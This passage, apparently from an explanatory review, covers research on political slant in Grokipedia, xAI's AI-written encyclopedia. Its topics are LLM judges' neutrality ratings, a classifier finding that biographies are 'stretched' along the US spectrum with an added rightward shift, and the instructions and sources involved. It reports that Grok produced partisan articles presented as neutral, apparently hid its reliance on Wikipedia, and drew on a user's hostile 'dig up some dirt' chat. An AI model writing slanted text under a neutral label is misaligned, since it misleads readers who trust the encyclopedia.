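Grok 4 rated 62 more articles biased in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues call this striking because Grok wrote Grokipedia. They conclude that the slant is in the articles and isn't just the result of biased judges.

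Grok rated Wikipedia's articles as slightly more neutral than Grokipedia's right-leaning ones. If xAI's training had moved Grok's whole idea of neutrality to the right, Grok should have done the reverse. This suggests that at least part of the slant came from the instructions or sources Grok had when writing the articles, not from a general change in how it judges political text.

Grok 4 may not have written everything it judged, however, because xAI had released newer versions of Grok by the time Vlahos and colleagues collected the articles.

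The judges may also favour Wikipedia for reasons unrelated to politics. Language models learn from Wikipedia in pretraining, so they may treat its style as the standard for neutral writing. The definition of neutrality in the judges' prompt also drew on Wikipedia's policy. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs, 86% stayed exactly the same. The definition is therefore an unlikely cause, but the test can't rule out a preference acquired in training.

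Grok's gap was the smallest of the four, and Claude's strictness doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers averaged the size of the ratings, ignoring direction, Grok's average was 11% higher for Grokipedia than for Wikipedia, while the other judges' averages were 34% to 60% higher. Grok may share some of the slant and so fail to notice it, or it may be less sensitive to differences between texts. A tester could distinguish these explanations by giving all four judges deliberately slanted articles, half to the left and half to the right. If Grok missed the slant only in the right-wing articles, it would share that slant.

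### How Grokipedia stretches the American spectrum

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to members of the current Congress. It covered 1,162 politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, five days after the midterm elections.

They measured each biography's lean with a classifier, a small model that only labels text. For each sentence, it estimates the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law restricting abortion in 2019, but Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "A longstanding pro-life advocate".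 The classifier put the probability that the author supports conservatives at almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's.

In February, 89% of the Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of the Democrats' biographies. The average shift was 0.126 for the Republicans and 0.001 for the Democrats.

This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos argue that it isn't. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, they used a score calculated from their votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. On Wikipedia, the lean of a biography rose by 0.210 for each point on this scale. On Grokipedia it rose by 0.437, about twice as steeply. Grokipedia's shift relative to Wikipedia is therefore roughly 0.067 + 0.227 × the politician's score:

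| Voting score | Shift on Grokipedia |
|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | −0.069, to the left |
| −0.3 | −0.001, almost none |
| 0 | +0.067, to the right |
| +0.3 | +0.135, to the right |
| +0.6 (very conservative) | +0.203, to the right |

Koch and Posztos call this stretching. How far a biography moves depends on how the politician voted, and Grokipedia's slope is about twice Wikipedia's within each party. Simple favouritism would make the shift depend on party instead. The Democrats' average shift of nearly zero is misleading, because the biographies of the most liberal ones move left and those of moderates move right.

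Besides stretching each politician's position away from the middle, the formula adds a shift of 0.067 to the right, so even someone exactly in the middle would move. The shift and the stretching move Republicans in the same direction but work against each other for liberal Democrats, so Grokipedia can treat the parties unequally even if it applies the same rule to everyone.

Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The regression by Vlahos and colleagues doesn't fit this idea well. Left-wing politicians' supporters would flatter them too, but for a party one standard deviation to the left on economics, the expected difference is −0.165 + 0.226 = +0.061, slightly in Wikipedia's favour. However, only 75 of the 1,394 politicians in Vlahos and colleagues' study were American, and the study measured how favourable an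 article was, not how partisan it sounded.

The classifier also can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions. If more of an article's sentences covered abortion votes and fewer covered childhood, the article would appear more partisan even if every sentence were fair. Koch and Posztos found the same pattern in the pairs of articles closest in length, but articles of equal length can still cover different things. They also counted phrases typical of Republican speeches in Congress. These were more common in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia in biographies of Republicans, but not in biographies of Democrats.

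### February to November

Grokipedia changed considerably between the two measurements. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) traced a mass rewrite to 14 March and found no sign of changes to articles after 24 April. Updates resumed in September, and xAI released version 0.3 at the end of that month.

The lean hardly changed. The average shift went from 0.126 to 0.125 for the Republicans whom Koch and Posztos had measured in February, and from 0.001 to 0.000 for the Democrats. xAI released several new versions of Grok over those months, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the encyclopedia the newer models rewrote. The lean may have held steady because the instructions and sources stayed the same, or because most of the text did.

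Koch and Posztos also looked for favouritism towards Musk's political allies. Musk's campaign group, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. Those candidates' biographies shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference could be chance, and the test could have missed modest favouritism. The test also can't show whether Musk's politics influenced the instructions for the whole encyclopedia.

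### Instructions, sources and the missing comparison

xAI hasn't published the instructions for writing Grokipedia. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, a longer version of their later study, suspected a deliberate decision by its creators, because the rightward shift in sources was concentrated in contested articles. That is suggestive, but a model with a political slant would show it mostly on contested subjects anyway, since an article on a power station offers few sides to take.

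There is better evidence for one specific instruction. xAI probably told Grok not to cite Wikipedia, its main source. 404 Media found stray text such as "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki" in some published pages. Triedman and Mantzarlis found only 445 citations to Wikipedia and its sister sites in the whole first version, even though more than half of its articles were credited to Wikipedia. This instruction would push Grok towards other sources without mentioning politics.

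Grok's use of outside sources is fairly well established. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes one published article that contains traces of calls to search tools and another that confuses a politician with a basketball player, as a program might after retrieving pages about both. Some of the retrieved pages were Grok's own conversations with X users, to which Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 1,050 citations. One conversation, cited to support a claim about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, begins with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. A user's hostile question could therefore influence an article presented as neutral.

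News sources alone probably don't explain the lean in Grokipedia's biographies. Mohammadi and Yasseri found that the outlets Grokipedia cited in rewritten articles still mostly leaned left, while Koch and Posztos found that nine in ten biographies of Republicans leaned further right than on Wikipedia. But the ratings Mohammadi and Yasseri used cover only widely shared news sites, and Grokipedia relies more than Wikipedia on academic papers, government pages and social media. Even with identical sources, Grok would choose which facts to include and how to phrase them.

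Unreliable ratings could have exaggerated the differences. In the study by Vlahos and colleagues, all four models agreed on the rating of 34% of Wikipedia's articles but only 14% of Grokipedia's, and no human raters checked their work. Still, Koch and Posztos used a different kind of judge, a classifier, and it also found a lean to the right in articles on right-wing politicians. The lean could be an error only if the models and the classifier were all wrong in the same direction.

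Neither study included biographies by other AI models. A researcher could give GPT and Claude the sources that Grokipedia cites, ask each for a neutral biography of the same politicians, and run the results through the same classifier. If those biographies also stretched the spectrum, the effect would be common among language models, and only Grokipedia's additional shift to the right would need an explanation specific to xAI.
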